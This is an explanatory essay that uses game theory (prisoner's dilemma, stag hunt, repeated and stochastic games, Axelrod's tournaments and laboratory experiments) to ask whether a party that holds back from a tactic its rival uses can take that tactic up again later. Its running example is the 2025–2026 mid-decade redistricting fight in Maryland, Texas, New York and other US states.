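# Unilateral restraint when rivals break a norm: whether a tactic given up can be taken back

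## What unilateral restraint gives up

Unilateral restraint means declining to use a tactic that a rival uses or may soon use. Armed states, political parties and companies, including AI developers, face this choice, and critics often accuse the side that holds back of disarming itself. The Maryland Senate faced it in October 2025. That summer, Texas Republicans had redrawn their state's congressional map mid-decade to win more seats in the US House of Representatives. Democrats controlled Maryland's legislature and held seven of the state's eight House seats, and a new map might have won them the eighth.

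The Senate left the map alone. Its Democratic president, Bill Ferguson, told his colleagues in a letter that his reason was risk, though he also believed that redrawing maps mid-decade damages trust in democracy (Ferguson, 2025). In 2022 a judge had struck down an earlier Democratic map as "a product of extreme partisan gerrymandering" (drawing district lines to favour a party). The legislature replaced that map and the challengers dropped their claims, so Maryland's highest court never reviewed the replacement, which is now in force. A new map would invite a new lawsuit, probably delay the 2026 primary, and might end with the court drawing the districts. Ferguson noted that 31.5% of Maryland's registered voters are Republicans. A map in proportion to registration would give Republicans two or three of the eight seats instead of one (0.315 × 8 ≈ 2.5, a calculation not in his letter).

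The Maryland case illustrates all the basic terms. A *norm* is a shared expectation that nobody will use a certain tactic, whether or not a law forbids it. In this case, states are expected to redraw congressional maps only once a decade, after the census. The *tactic* is the act the norm rules out, together with the skill, equipment and legal power a party needs to perform it. A legislature with the mapmakers and the votes but no authority to change the map has only part of the tactic. *Defection* is using the tactic while the norm is in force, as Texas did. *Restraint* is not using it, and restraint is unilateral when the rival defects or may defect. *Retaliation* is using the tactic because the rival used it first. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) describes California's new map, which favours Democrats, as a direct response to the Republican plans in Texas.

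### The payoffs

Game theorists usually model such a choice with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (here, to restrain themselves) or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S. A player gets T (the temptation) for defecting alone, R (the reward) if both cooperate, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. Any numbers in that order produce the dilemma. A common set, from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The table lists the party's own payoff first and its rival's second.

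| | Rival restrains | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Party restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Party defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival holds back, the party gets 5 by defecting and 3 by holding back. If the rival defects, the party gets 1 by defecting and 0 by holding back. Defecting is better for the party in both cases, and the same is true for the rival, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its move alone.

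A party that holds back while its rival defects therefore gives up P − S = 1 point a round. Its payoff has fallen from 3 to 0, but retaliating in that round would recover only one of those three points, because the rival's defection took away the other two. Retaliation would also cut the rival's payoff from 5 to 1. One party's gain in House seats is the other's loss, so a party may well count that cut as a benefit to itself. If it does, its own payoffs should include the benefit from the start, because a payoff in this model stands for whatever the player is pursuing. For such a party P − S is larger than 1, though the order of the four payoffs may be the same.

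Redistricting is a prisoner's dilemma only if both parties prefer mutual restraint (R) to mutual gerrymandering (P). If Democratic maps cancel out Republican ones, the seat count ends up roughly where it started, but the parties have lost competitive districts or public trust. A party that cares about neither has no reason to prefer mutual restraint.

A different game, the stag hunt, fits some rivalries better. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Here R is greater than T, so a player whose partner holds back does best by holding back too. Lowering only T, from 5 to 2, turns the table above into a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and a player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains itself. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3p and defection has one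 of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one half. With T back at 5, defection's expected payoff is 1 + 4p, which is more than 3p for any p. Reassurance about the rival's intentions can therefore make restraint the better choice in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Restraint against a rival that has certainly defected lowers a player's payoff by 1 in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Which game is being played matters when some rivals have yet to move, and Ferguson thought Maryland was in that position. His counterparts in other states had told him that several Republican-led states were resisting pressure to redraw, and were able to mostly because Maryland and other Democratic states were also holding back. In his view, those states would redraw if Maryland did, wiping out its one-seat gain. On his account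 their legislatures were playing a stag hunt, although fear of later retaliation would also make them hold back in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

His evidence was private conversation, and later events neither confirm nor refute his claim. In August 2026, CBS News' *Maryland lawmakers approve redistricting amendment, sending congressional map changes to voters* (2026) listed eight states with maps redrawn to help Republicans, including Florida, Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee, although Maryland still had its old map. But California had retaliated by then, and in April the US Supreme Court had weakened the Voting Rights Act, which gave Southern Republicans new grounds for changing districts with large minority populations.

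### Two claims in one charge

Common Cause, an advocacy group that had long opposed gerrymandering, changed its position in August 2025. It still refused to endorse partisan maps, but it would no longer oppose countermeasures that met certain fairness criteria, including proportionality to the threat from other states. A blanket condemnation, it said, "would amount to a call for unilateral political disarmament" (Common Cause, 2025). Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, used the same metaphor after his party won the House in November 2026. In an interview quoted in ABC News' *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026), he said he wanted Congress to ban partisan and mid-decade gerrymandering, but "we're not going to unilaterally disarm" if Republicans carried on.

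That phrase combines two claims, and either can be true without the other. The *cost claim* is that the restrained party does worse now than it would by using the tactic, so P is greater than S in the right-hand column of the table. The *irreversibility claim* is that the party will not have the tactic later, when it may want it, so it will no longer be able to choose the table's bottom row.

Maryland comes close to a case where restraint gave something up but the tactic could still be taken back. The Senate passed up a chance at one seat in the 2026 election. The New Republic's *Pathetic*, an opinion piece attacking the decision, pointed out that a single seat could decide who controlled the House, and that a new map for that year would be even harder to carry out once the candidate filing deadline had passed. Democrats won the House without the eighth Maryland seat. The decision did not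 bind anyone in later years. In August 2026 the legislature, with Ferguson now in favour, proposed a constitutional amendment to remove the grounds on which the judge had rejected the earlier map. Voters approved it in November, as CBS News' *Maryland voters approve Question 3 for congressional redistricting* (2026) reported, and lawmakers may now draw a new map in time for 2028, on firmer legal ground than they had in 2025.

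A party can permanently give up a tactic without losing anything at the time. Suppose a party already holds every seat in its state, so a new map can't win it any more, and it writes a ban on mid-decade maps into the state constitution. Ten years later, the party has lost voters and is losing seats that a new map would save, but the ban prevents it from drawing one.

The claimed loss from restraint is hard to check, because P − S compares two outcomes and only one of them happens. Before the election, The New Republic put the Republican gain at around nine seats if Democrats did nothing. Afterwards, ABC News reported that Democrats would hold most of the 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour. Forecasters at the Cook Political Report had rated nine of the redrawn districts as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic, and Cameron wrote that Republicans had lost all nine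 by early the next morning. A party can lose seats with new maps and still lose fewer than it would have lost with the old ones, so these results don't show that the tactic was worthless or that a party which abstained would have lost nothing by it. Kosuke Imai, a professor of government and statistics at Harvard, had told Newsweek before the vote that Republican results "would be worse if there were no mid-decade redistricting". That was a prediction, so the size of the benefit remains unknown.

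The claim that restraint leaves a party worse off may be false for some parties. Ferguson thought a new map could lose Maryland Democrats a seat they already had, which would put P below S. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rejected a "tit-for-tat approach" in *Redistricting* (2025) because redrawing maps mid-cycle wears away public trust. A party that valued that trust above the seats at stake would also rank S above P.

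### Four degrees of giving up a tactic

How far the irreversibility claim holds depends a good deal on how the party gave the tactic up. The least binding way is to decline to use it this time. Democrats won full control of Pennsylvania's state government in November 2026, and when NBC News asked Governor Josh Shapiro about redrawing the map, his answer left the option open for next year: "It's not on our agenda at this time."

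If Shapiro had left out "at this time" and named a period of years, he would have made a promise, which is a stronger form of restraint. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has kept its arsenal throughout. A promise doesn't remove the skill, equipment or legal power to act. A party that breaks one loses credibility, possibly a great deal, but it can act immediately.

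A party that has made the tactic illegal for itself, by contrast, has to undo the law before it can use the tactic again. New York's Democrats vowed to answer the Republican maps, but the state constitution prevented them. They had their majority and had redrawn the map as recently as 2024, so they lacked only the legal power. According to WTOP's *New York Democrats take first steps toward an aggressive 2028 redistricting plan* (2026), an amendment needs two approvals from the legislature over two years and then a referendum. Democrats introduced one in June 2026, and the earliest election it could affect is that of 2028. The *restoration lag* is the time between deciding to use a forgone tactic again and being able to use it. New York's lag ruled out a reply in the 2026 election, which is a loss of 1 on the scale above.

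A party gives up the most when it destroys its means of using the tactic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which people without a government decide whether to give up their arms. All of them gain if everyone disarms, but a single holdout can subjugate the rest and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The payoffs match those of the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating alone (S) is also worse than mutual defection (P). The payoff table doesn't cover later rounds. In the standard repeated game, a restrained player can choose again each round, but people who have destroyed their weapons must first make new ones, and the holdout may be able to stop them.

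"Disarmament" describes that last situation. A state that has scrapped its missiles must build more before it can threaten anyone with them. A listener who accepts the word therefore accepts that restraint is irreversible, usually without evidence, as well as that it puts a party at a disadvantage. Other language in the redistricting fight was also military. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said of Texas, "They fired the first shot" (Michigan Public, 2025), and Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, spoke in The Colorado Sun of having "a gun against your head".

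Yet most restraint in politics and business is of the two lighter kinds. For example, a governor leaves a map off the agenda, or a company declines to copy a competitor's misleading advertisement or publishes a policy that it is free to rewrite. Maryland's governor Wes Moore, who had wanted a new map all along, told ABC News that Democrats should not "unilaterally, put our weapons down". That image fits these cases better than disarmament does, because a weapon that someone has put down is still within reach. New York's Democrats were closer to being disarmed, since they had the votes for a new map in 2026 but no lawful way to use them before the election.

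## Restraint and retaliation when the game repeats

Rival parties, states and companies usually meet more than once. Americans elect a new House every two years, so a party that did not redraw its map in 2026 will face the same opponent in 2028. Game theorists model such a rivalry as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play the same game round after round and each sees the other's last move before moving again. Each round can have the same payoffs as the single game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0).

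In the standard repeated game, both moves are available in every round, so the claim that a tactic given up cannot be taken back is false by assumption. The model excludes games in which past moves change later options. It can therefore show at most that a player loses something by restraint, not that restraint is disarmament.

A party loses P − S, or 1 point, in each round that it shows restraint while its rival defects. Points in later rounds usually count for less than points now. The *discount factor*, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one point in the next round. At δ = 0.9, a party that shows restraint for five rounds loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1 points, and the loss stops as soon as the party retaliates. If it never retaliated, it would lose 10 points in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that δ can also stand for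 the chance that the players meet again, so a party that expects the rivalry to end soon should use a low δ.

### What deters a rival

Holding back can pay if it keeps the rival cooperating, and a rival cooperates when it expects to lose more from retaliation than it gains by defecting. The harshest threat is a plan that game theorists call grim: restrain yourself until the rival defects once, then defect for ever. A rival that cooperates with a grim player gets 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A rival that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

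3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

For other payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

*Tit-for-tat* is milder. The player cooperates in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. A rival that always defects gets 5, 1, 1, 1, …, just as it would against a grim player, so deterring it requires the same δ of at least 1/2. But a rival can also defect once, cooperate during the one round of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation, which gives it 5, 0, 3, 3 instead of 3, 3, 3, 3. It gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so retaliation deters it only if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3. The general formula for this threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). A rival with a δ of 0.6 would therefore cooperate with a grim player but exploit a tit-for-tat player.

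Whether the threat of retaliation deters a rival depends on the rival's discount factor, δ. A rival governor who expects to leave office before the other side can retaliate has little reason to fear retaliation, however patient the other side is.

These thresholds also assume that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, each will defect in that round, because no retaliation can follow. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, people seldom follow it that far. In long games of fixed length, they behave much as they do in games without a known end, except in the final few rounds.

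When the players' patience, δ, is above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If each player expects the other to always defect, both do best by always defecting, whatever the value of δ. A party deciding whether to hold back therefore has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and a single defection is often poor evidence.

### One mistake between two retaliators

Players sometimes defect by accident, or seem to defect when they haven't. A legislature that redraws its map under a court order may look to the other side as if it chose to. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and the rival defects once by mistake. In the next round, the party copies that defection while the rival copies the party's earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting. The table shows what the party gets if it retaliates and if it lets the first defection pass.

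| | Mistake | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Party retaliates** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Party forgives once** | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

From round 1 onwards, alternating retaliation is worth 5/(1 − δ²) to the party and forgiving is worth 3/(1 − δ). Forgiving is better when 3(1 + δ) > 5, which means δ must be above 2/3. At δ = 0.9, forgiving is worth 30 and retaliating is worth 26.3. At δ = 0.5, forgiving is worth 6 and retaliating is worth 6.7.

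The figure of 2/3 appears twice because the two decisions have the same structure. A party deciding whether to retaliate, like a rival considering a first defection, faces an opponent that is about to cooperate and will then copy whatever that party does. If both sides are more than patient enough for tit-for-tat to deter a first defection, they will also lose by retaliating after a slip. Game theorists say that tit-for-tat is not *subgame perfect*, because it is a good reply to itself as long as no one defects, but after a defection a player would do better to depart from it.

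Forgiveness gains nothing against a rival that always defects. Each time the party forgives, it gets 0 instead of 1, and the rival defects again. The party usually can't tell at first whether the rival slipped or will always defect, but wrongly retaliating loses more than wrongly forgiving. At δ = 0.9, forgiving one defection and then returning to tit-for-tat gains 3.7 points if the rival is a tit-for-tat player that slipped, and loses 1 point if the rival always defects. Leaving aside any later mistakes, forgiving once is the better choice if the chance of a slip is above about 21% (1 ÷ 4.7).

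Over a long game, even rare mistakes do a lot of damage. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make the wrong move will spend equal time in all four cells of the payoff table, and their average falls to (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose at random.

One remedy is to forgive a random share of defections, g. Molander worked out in 1985 how large g can be before a rival can exploit it, and Nowak and Sigmund studied the strategy in 1992 under the name *generous tit-for-tat*. A rival that defects once gains 2 immediately and, with probability 1 − g, loses 3 in the next round. If the rival is so patient that it counts both rounds equally, defecting brings no profit as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3. (A rival that always defects averages 1 + 4g a round, which exceeds the 3 from mutual cooperation only when g is above 1/2.) The Stanford Encyclopedia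 of Philosophy gives the rate for these payoffs as 25%, but the formula it takes from Molander yields one third. The limit is lower for a less patient rival, about 26% at δ = 0.9.

When each side forgives a third of defections, an echo lasts two retaliations on average. Against a permanent defector, a player who forgives at that rate loses a third of a point a round, while a player who never retaliates loses a full point.

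The other remedy is for the side that made the mistake to repair it. The economist Robert Sugden considered players who know when they have defected by accident, although their opponents don't, and who atone for it. In the version theorists call *contrite tit-for-tat*, the offender accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back. The injured party gets 0, then 5, and then 3 in every later round. A rival can't exploit this strategy by defecting on purpose, because the injured side always retaliates. The strategy fails when one player misperceives cooperation as defection, because the wrongly accused player has no mistake to atone for and sees the retaliation as a new attack.

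### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through a computer tournament for which the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers to submit programs in 1979. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) gives the design and the full scores. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 each, and two that always defected 200 each. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504. It also won a second tournament, which had 62 entries and no fixed last round, even though contestants had seen an analysis of the first.

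Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties. It was nice, meaning that it never defected first. It also retaliated, forgave, and was clear enough for opponents to work out what it was doing. The first tournament is strong evidence that niceness helped, since the eight nice programs took the top eight places.

Axelrod ranked strategies by total points. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does, and it would have come last if he had counted matches won. A party that cares only about its margin over its rival isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual restraint and mutual defection are both draws, so Axelrod's results don't apply to it.

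Rapoport and his co-authors also tested how far the result depended on the format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and let the group winners meet in a final, using Axelrod's scores. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%. So the rule "never defect first" held up under the new format much better than tit-for-tat did.

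Later contests with larger fields support the same conclusion. At a tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, under rules close to his, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of 50. One of the top two programs, Omega tit-for-tat, plays tit-for-tat but counts signs that the match has fallen into an echo. When the count passes a limit, it cooperates to break the cycle. It defects permanently against opponents whose erratic or exploitative play passes a separate limit. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, that tit-for-tat never won.

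Noise makes immediate retaliation look even worse. In one tournament where each move had a 10% chance of being flipped, tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21. *Tit-for-two-tats*, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, was among the programs that finished ahead of it. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that when the 176 strategies played with 5% noise, a program designed to cope with mistakes came first. The program that always defected won more individual matches than almost any other but had a poor total score.

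No strategy is best against every set of opponents. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020) covers 195 strategies in 45,686 tournaments, with and without noise, and the successful ones tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. A strategy that does well among cooperators may do badly among defectors, so a tournament's results depend on which strategies people enter. Axelrod's tournaments are therefore weak evidence for any exact rule of retaliation in politics or arms control, where the mix of strategies may be quite different.

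### How people play

Experimenters have also paid people to play the game. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, two subjects played each other over computers, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability that both knew. This probability serves as δ. When a game ended, the subjects changed partners and began another, so they could learn from experience.

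The thresholds predict defection better than they predict cooperation. By their seventh game, subjects cooperated in the first round 14% of the time when δ was too low for even grim retaliation to deter defection, and only 49% of the time when it was high enough.

The missing factor seems to be doubt about the other player. The threshold for grim, (T − R)/(T − P), doesn't contain S, so in theory the loss from cooperating alone doesn't affect whether cooperation can last. In the experiments it mattered a good deal. Subjects cooperated very little in a treatment with δ = 0.75 where that loss was eight times the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

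Under a stricter test, a player should cooperate only if that is the better choice when the other is equally likely to be a grim player or a permanent defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this holds when δ is at least 0.6. Starting with cooperation then risks 1 point and may gain (4δ − 2)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.75 the possible gain is 4 points, so cooperation is worth trying if the rival has a 20% chance of reciprocating. At 0.9 the gain is 16 points and a 6% chance is enough. First-round cooperation in the seventh game was 56% in treatments that passed this test and 16% in those that failed it. The claim that restraint hurts the player who tries it therefore has some psychological force even where the arithmetic gives it little support, because people who fear being the only one to hold back often defect when the odds favour holding back.

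Dal Bó and Fréchette also compared estimates of which strategies subjects used. Permanent defection, grim and tit-for-tat together accounted for more than half of play in 15 of 17 treatments. Unconditional cooperation was rare, at 8% or less in all treatments but one. Subjects who showed restraint were nearly always ready to retaliate, which is a reason not to read restraint in the early rounds as a lasting commitment.

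All these subjects saw exactly what their partners had chosen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), however, a computer reversed each move with a known probability. The 384 subjects, recruited at Harvard, had a 7/8 chance of playing another round after each one. They learned when the computer had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell a deliberate defection from an accident. The table covers the last four games of each session in the treatments where a player who cooperated gave up 2 points and the partner gained 8.

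| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| **1 in 16** | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| **1 in 8** | 59% | 66% | 32% |

In games with noise, most subjects did not retaliate after the first defection, and many explained afterwards that they had assumed it was a mistake. The most common cooperative strategies were versions of tit-for-tat and grim that retaliated only after two or three defections in a row. Few people played ordinary tit-for-tat. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones in the treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. When the benefit of cooperation fell to 1.5 times its cost, permanent defection was the only equilibrium, the most common strategy and the one that earned the most. FORRT's replication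 atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

Laboratory players, unlike political parties, get to practise. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates for one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a subject's first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. A legislature may face a broken norm only once in a generation, so its members may behave more like beginners. It is also still unclear exactly what determines cooperation in these games, according to Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko's introduction to a newer preregistered experiment.

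### How long to hold back

In the repeated game, critics of restraint are right that a player who always cooperates invites exploitation. A rival facing such a player gets 5 a round by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and its choice now doesn't affect how that player acts later. The rival should therefore defect every time, at any δ, which leaves the restrained party with 0. Restraint can influence a rival only if the rival expects defection to end it.

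Restraint needn't end at the first defection, though. Suppose a party puts up with L rounds of defection and then defects forever. A rival that always defects gets 5 points a round for L rounds and 1 a round after that, which is no better than steady cooperation as long as δ^L is at least 1/2. The party can therefore wait up to two rounds before retaliating at δ = 0.75, and up to six at δ = 0.9. The six-round wait loses the party 4.7 points compared with retaliating from the start.

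This delay deters only a rival that intends to defect permanently. A rival that knows the rule can defect without punishment by stopping just short of the limit. Tit-for-two-tats has the same weakness. A rival that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 3, 5, 3 and never triggers retaliation, while the patient party scores 0, 3, 0, 3. When both sides see every move correctly and neither makes a move by mistake, ignoring the first defection only lets the rival defect once without punishment.

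Noise justifies patience but also limits how long it should last. Suppose a party with δ = 0.9 thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival is a tit-for-tat player who slips 5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is a permanent defector. After one defection, the chance that the rival slipped is 31% (0.045 out of 0.145). Forgiving once is worthwhile if that chance is above 21%, so the party should let the defection pass. A second defection in a row cuts the chance to about 2%, and the party should retaliate. If the party had initially thought the two types equally likely, the first defection would have left only a 5% chance of a slip, too little to justify waiting.

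Texas Republicans redrew their map deliberately and in public, so the Maryland Senate could not justify patience by arguing that the redraw might have been a mistake. A repeated-game argument for the Senate's restraint has to rest on Ferguson's claim about the Republican-led states that had not yet redrawn their maps.

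## How restraint today can change tomorrow's choices

In the standard repeated game, a player who has held back for fifty rounds can still defect in the fifty-first. New York's Democrats could not defect in 2026, because they first had to amend the state constitution. A model of their position needs a *state*, a record of which moves each player has available and what those moves are currently worth. The state can include a party's skill, its legal power and its strength relative to its rival, all of which can change with what the players do.

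Game theorists call this a *stochastic game*. In each round, the state and the players' choices together determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible state in the next round. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a special case with only one state. Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game.

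Three states are enough to describe a tactic that a party holds back from using. The tactic is *ready* if the party can use it this round, and *lapsed* if the party must first wait or spend resources. It is *closed* if the party can never use it again, or if using it would no longer recover anything. Closed is an *absorbing* state, which *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) defines as one that play never leaves, whatever the players do.

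Restraint can leave a party in a worse position later in several ways. People who stop practising a skill lose it, which lengthens the restoration lag. A weapons programme, for example, may have to train new engineers before it can build anything. A party that writes its restraint into law faces a restoration cost, which is the money or political effort needed to repeal that law. A rival may also use its gains to protect them, for example by rewriting the voting rules after winning a majority. The result is *lock-in*, where the rival keeps what it won even after the restrained party takes up the tactic again.

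Restraint doesn't have to cause any of these changes. A party can keep practising a tactic without using it, and conditions for using it can even become more favourable while the party waits, as the law did for Maryland's Democrats.

Defection changes the state too. In *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, cooperation builds up a shared resource and leads to a game with higher payoffs, while defection runs the resource down. Suppose that after any defection, all four payoffs are one point lower (4, 2, 0 and −1) until both players cooperate again. This is much like one of the games in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, where only mutual cooperation leads to the more profitable state. A rival that defects against a grim player now gets 5 once and 0 in every later round, so the threat deters it when δ is at least 0.4, instead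 of 0.5 in the fixed game. If public trust is such a resource, and the rival values it, the rival has more reason to hold back than in the fixed game.

Repeated play doesn't help sustain restraint, however, when a single unanswered defection can end the game. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit-for-tat is useless to them because a dead player can't retaliate in the next round.

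### Adding up the cost

Most cases lie between the gunslingers and the fixed game. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real rivalry. A party loses 1 point each round it leaves a defection unanswered, and its δ is 0.95. It holds back for four rounds and then decides to retaliate. The table compares this with retaliating from the start, and each row adds one assumption.

| Assumption added | Calculation | Total cost |
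|---|---|---|
| **Four rounds of restraint, then instant restoration** | 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ | 3.71 |
| **A restoration lag of four rounds** | The same sum over eight rounds | 6.73 |
| **A 20% chance that the way back closes for good** | 0.8 × 6.732 + 0.2 × 20 | 9.39 |
| **A restoration cost of 2, paid at round four if the way back is open** | 9.39 + 0.8 × 0.95⁴ × 2 | 10.69 |

The 20 in the third row is the value of losing a point in every round for ever, 1/(1 − 0.95). For n rounds of restraint, a lag of k rounds, a chance q of closure and a restoration cost r, the general formula is

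C = (1 − q) × [(1 − δⁿ⁺ᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿr] + q/(1 − δ).

Only the 3.71 points in the top row reflect an immediate loss from restraint. The other 6.98 points, about two thirds of the total, depend on the claim that the tactic is hard to get back. A critic who uses the total therefore needs evidence for the lag, the closure risk and the restoration cost.

Changing one of these inputs at a time shows how much each matters. The total is 10.69 when none of them changes.

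| Input | Total if it is zero | Total if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| **Restoration lag (4 rounds)** | 8.27 | 12.66 |
| **Chance of closure (20%)** | 8.36 | 13.02 |
| **Restoration cost (2 points)** | 9.39 | 11.99 |

The lag and the closure risk matter about equally here, and the restoration cost matters less, but this ranking depends heavily on patience. At δ = 0.8, the closure risk adds only 0.17 to a total of 4.98, because an impatient party gives distant rounds little weight. Most of that total comes from the four rounds of restraint. At δ = 0.99, the same 20% risk adds 18.45 to a total of 27.72. A party that plans for decades should therefore worry mainly about closure, even if it thinks closure is unlikely.

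The restoration cost alone can also keep a party from ever resuming the tactic. At round four, being able to retaliate from round eight onwards is worth 16.3 points. If the restoration cost exceeds that, the party is better off giving up the tactic, and its total loss is 20 points, the same as under a permanent legal ban.

Partial lock-in has a similar effect. If the rival is certain to keep a fifth of its gain after the party resumes the tactic, the party loses 0.2 points a round from then on. That adds 2.65 points to the 6.73 in the table's second row, the same amount that a 20% chance of losing everything would add.

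The closure risk probably grows with time, too. A 20% chance over four rounds is about 5.4% a round, which comes to 36% over eight. Eight rounds of restraint would then mean a loss of 13.9 points, compared with 12.4 if the risk stayed at 20%.

q should include only closures that early retaliation would have prevented. If it also includes closures that would have happened anyway, such as a court outlawing the tactic for everyone, the formula overstates what the party loses through restraint.

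### The break-even chance

Restraint may also bring the rival back. Let s be the chance that it does so after four rounds. From then on, the party gets R instead of P, or 2 points a round more than under mutual defection, and this is worth 0.95⁴ × 2 × 20 = 32.6 points today. Subtracting the 3.7 points lost during the wait leaves a gain of V = 28.9. If restraint fails, the party loses C = 10.7. Retaliating at once leads to mutual defection, which counts as zero here, less any permanent damage D that the retaliation does. Restraint is the better choice when

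sV − (1 − s)C > −D, that is, when s > (C − D)/(V + C).

If retaliation does no damage, the party should hold back when it sees more than a 27% chance of winning the rival back. If it could restore the tactic instantly and with certainty, C would be 3.7 and an 11% chance would be enough. The difficulty of getting the tactic back more than doubles the chance needed to justify restraint, but doesn't rule restraint out.

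Damage from retaliation lowers the required chance. Suppose the party loses 0.2 points a round for ever, so that D is 4. A party that retaliates later suffers the same damage later, which adds 2.1 to C and makes the required chance 21%. Ferguson was warning of this kind of damage when he said that a new Maryland map would set off Republican ones.

Retaliation may also bring the rival back, so restraint needs a higher chance of success to be the better choice. If four rounds of retaliation had a 10% chance of restoring mutual restraint, retaliating would be worth 3.3 points more, and restraint without the damage would need a 35% chance of success instead of 27%. Someone who argues for patience therefore has to show that it works better than retaliation would, not just that it sometimes works.

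A more patient party loses more if restraint fails but needs a smaller chance of success to justify trying it. At a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the party loses 27.7 points if restraint fails, but a 13% chance of success is enough because restored restraint is worth 192 points. At δ = 0.8, it loses only 5 points but needs an 81% chance.

### Option value and the choice that is easier to undo

The party in these calculations had to judge s at the start, but a party can often learn more by waiting, and economists have worked out the value of doing so. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when its future value to people is uncertain and the development can't be undone. They found that the chance to learn strengthens the case for waiting, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result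 the same year. The extra value is called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Companies face the same choice when they invest. Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that they can't recover most investment spending but can often postpone it until they know more about prices and costs. He and Avinash Dixit developed the idea in a 1994 book. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) examined how their option value relates to the one in environmental economics.

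Suppose a party gains 4 points by using a tactic if its rival will keep defecting, but loses 2 if the rival was about to return to restraint. The party thinks the two cases are equally likely and will know which is true after one round. If the rival keeps defecting, waiting that round reduces the gain from 4 points to 3.

If using the tactic is irreversible, using it now is worth (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Waiting and then using it only against a persistent defector is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the party should wait. Without the new information, waiting would be worth (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5, one point less.

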